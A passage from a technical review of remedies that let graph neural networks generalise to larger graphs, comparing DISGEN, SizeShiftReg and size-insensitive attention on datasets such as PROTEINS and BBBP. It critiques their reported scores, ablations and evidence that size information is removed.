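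DISGEN trains only on small graphs, and neither altered copy is larger than the original. The copies also carry over the first GNN's mistakes. If that GNN classified every molecule with more than 20 atoms as active, DISGEN could remove at most four atoms from a 25-atom molecule before the prediction changed. The smaller copy would still have more than 20 atoms and be classified as active, so training on it would not correct the size rule.

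### DISGEN's results and ablations

Huang and colleagues also report F1, but take the large test graphs from the largest tenth of each dataset. GraphSST2 contains sentences as grammar trees, each labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. The averages below come from the individual scores.

| Method | BBBP | PROTEINS | GraphSST2 | NCI1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 76.0 | 72.7 | 83.6 | 38.9 | 67.8 |
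| GCN, SizeShiftReg | 82.1 | 70.9 | 84.1 | 39.9 | 69.2 |
| GCN, CIGA, second version | 84.5 | 76.7 | 84.0 | 41.2 | 71.6 |
| GCN, DISGEN | 85.6 | 83.4 | 85.2 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| GIN | 65.2 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 30.9 | 63.8 |
| GIN, SizeShiftReg | 70.4 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 32.6 | 65.4 |
| GIN, CIGA, second version | 72.1 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 32.7 | 66.4 |
| GIN, DISGEN | 72.5 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 33.0 | 67.1 |

DISGEN has the highest score in every column for both networks, and it improves a graph transformer by 4.5 points on average. Its lead over CIGA is 2.8 points for GCN but 0.7 for GIN. Some of the paper's averages don't match the scores behind them. For example, the paper reports an average gain of 5.8 points for CIGA on GCN, but the four scores give an average of 3.8.

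These gains are hard to compare with their uncertainty because the units of the paper's standard deviations are unclear. The paper reports deviations such as 0.07 next to scores such as 85.63. If the deviations are in percentage points, the scores barely varied, whereas Li and colleagues found variations of several points for the same kinds of network. If the deviations are fractions, one of them would be 56 points around a mean of 90, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100.

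The same baselines score very differently in the two papers. On large PROTEINS graphs, plain GCN has an F1 of 72.7% here and 40.6% in the class-matched test, and plain GIN has 74.4% and 50.2%. The choice of test graphs probably explains much of the difference, so the two tables can't be combined into one ranking. Huang and colleagues don't include size-insensitive attention in their main comparison.

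On PROTEINS, GCN, GIN and the transformer all have slightly higher F1 scores on the large graphs than on the small ones, even without DISGEN. These scores show no failure on larger graphs for DISGEN to fix, yet GCN gains more from it on PROTEINS than on any other dataset.

For GCN, removing either the altered copies or the decoupling loss from DISGEN lowers the score by 5 to 6 points on average, which is most of the method's benefit. Replacing the decoupling loss with a standard penalty on cosine similarity lowers it by about as much. The parts therefore seem to work only in combination.

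The results on PROTEINS are different, as they were for the other two remedies. A version with the cosine penalty but without the altered copies or the decoupling loss reaches 82.4%, only a point below the full method. Without the copies, the size encoder gets no training signal about which graphs differ in size, so removing size information can't explain this version's gain of almost 10 points over plain GCN.

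### Do the networks stop using size?

None of the main experiments in the three papers tests whether the number of nodes can be predicted from the learned representation. A simple test would be to train a small regression model to predict $\log n$ from the trained network's graph vectors, then measure its error on held-out graphs to see how much size information remains. Comparing the errors for networks trained with and without the remedy would show whether the remedy removes any of this information.

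Buffelli and colleagues compare embeddings by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for perfectly aligned sets of vectors and 0 for unrelated ones. With SizeShiftReg, the embeddings of coarsened graphs are more similar to those of the originals, which is roughly what the penalty trains the network to achieve. The comparison doesn't test real large graphs, and node embeddings could agree even if the readout still counts them. Li and colleagues show that the spectra of the input graphs vary with size, but they don't show that their attention makes the final vector vary less.

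Huang and colleagues make the strongest claim, since they attribute DISGEN's gains to the separation of size and task information. As evidence, they report higher F1 scores, which drop when they remove parts of the method. The error $D$ resembles a probe, but its target is the learned size vector instead of the number of nodes. If that vector fails to capture size, $D$ can be large even when the task vector contains all the size information.

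A probe alone wouldn't show whether the classifier relies on size either. A vector can contain the number of nodes without the classifier using it, and size may be recoverable from structure that the classifier legitimately needs, such as the number of rings. The probe would have to be combined with a size-matched sample or padding, which test whether predictions depend on size.

### Little evidence from social graphs

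Buffelli and colleagues tested SizeShiftReg on one social network dataset, Deezer. The MCC rose from 0.49 to 0.59 for GCN, from 0.55 to 0.61 for GIN and from 0.59 to 0.64 for PNA. They used the same settings as before, including the penalty's strength and the coarsening ratios, so the improvement didn't come from tuning them for Deezer.

The scores are hard to reconcile with those of Yehudai and colleagues, who also trained on the smaller half of the graphs in a Deezer dataset and tested on the largest tenth. Their ordinary networks were right 41% of the time on a test set where 65% of the graphs belonged to one class, so their MCC can't have exceeded 0.19. The experiments must differ in some important way, perhaps in the graphs or the node features.

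Li and colleagues tested size-insensitive attention, a remedy for biological graphs, only on molecules and proteins. Its emphasis on cycle length may not suit discussion threads or friendship networks, where most cycles are probably triangles. DISGEN's main experiments include no social networks, but they do include sentences, where it adds only 0.2 to 1.7 points. Yehudai and colleagues tested their self-supervised remedy on three social datasets, so it has the broadest evidence of this kind, although it needs unlabelled large graphs.

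### When a few large graphs are available

Buffelli and colleagues say the best option is to add larger graphs to the training set if small ones lack the relevant information. Many datasets contain such graphs. The largest tenth of graphs in PROTEINS average 138 nodes, compared with 15 for the smaller half, and contain about 36% of the dataset's nodes. The largest tenth contains about 26% of the nodes in DD and about 21% in NCI1.

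A few large graphs can have either too little influence on training or too much. Ordinary training averages the loss over graphs, so a protein with 138 nodes counts as much as one with 15, and the many small proteins dominate the average. But batch normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers, usually averages over all the nodes in a batch, so the large protein counts about nine times as much as the small one. A sum readout also gives the large protein larger activations.

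Adding large graphs to the training set would address unfamiliar neighbourhoods and activations, but it could strengthen a size shortcut. In PROTEINS, 101 of the 112 largest graphs belong to one class, while most of the smaller half belong to the other. Size is therefore a more useful predictor for a network trained on all the graphs than for one trained only on the small ones. Reweighting, as in OOD-GNN, could balance the classes among the large proteins, but each of the 11 in the minority class would need about nine times the weight of each of the other 101. The network would then learn what distinguishes the classes at that size largely from those 11 proteins.
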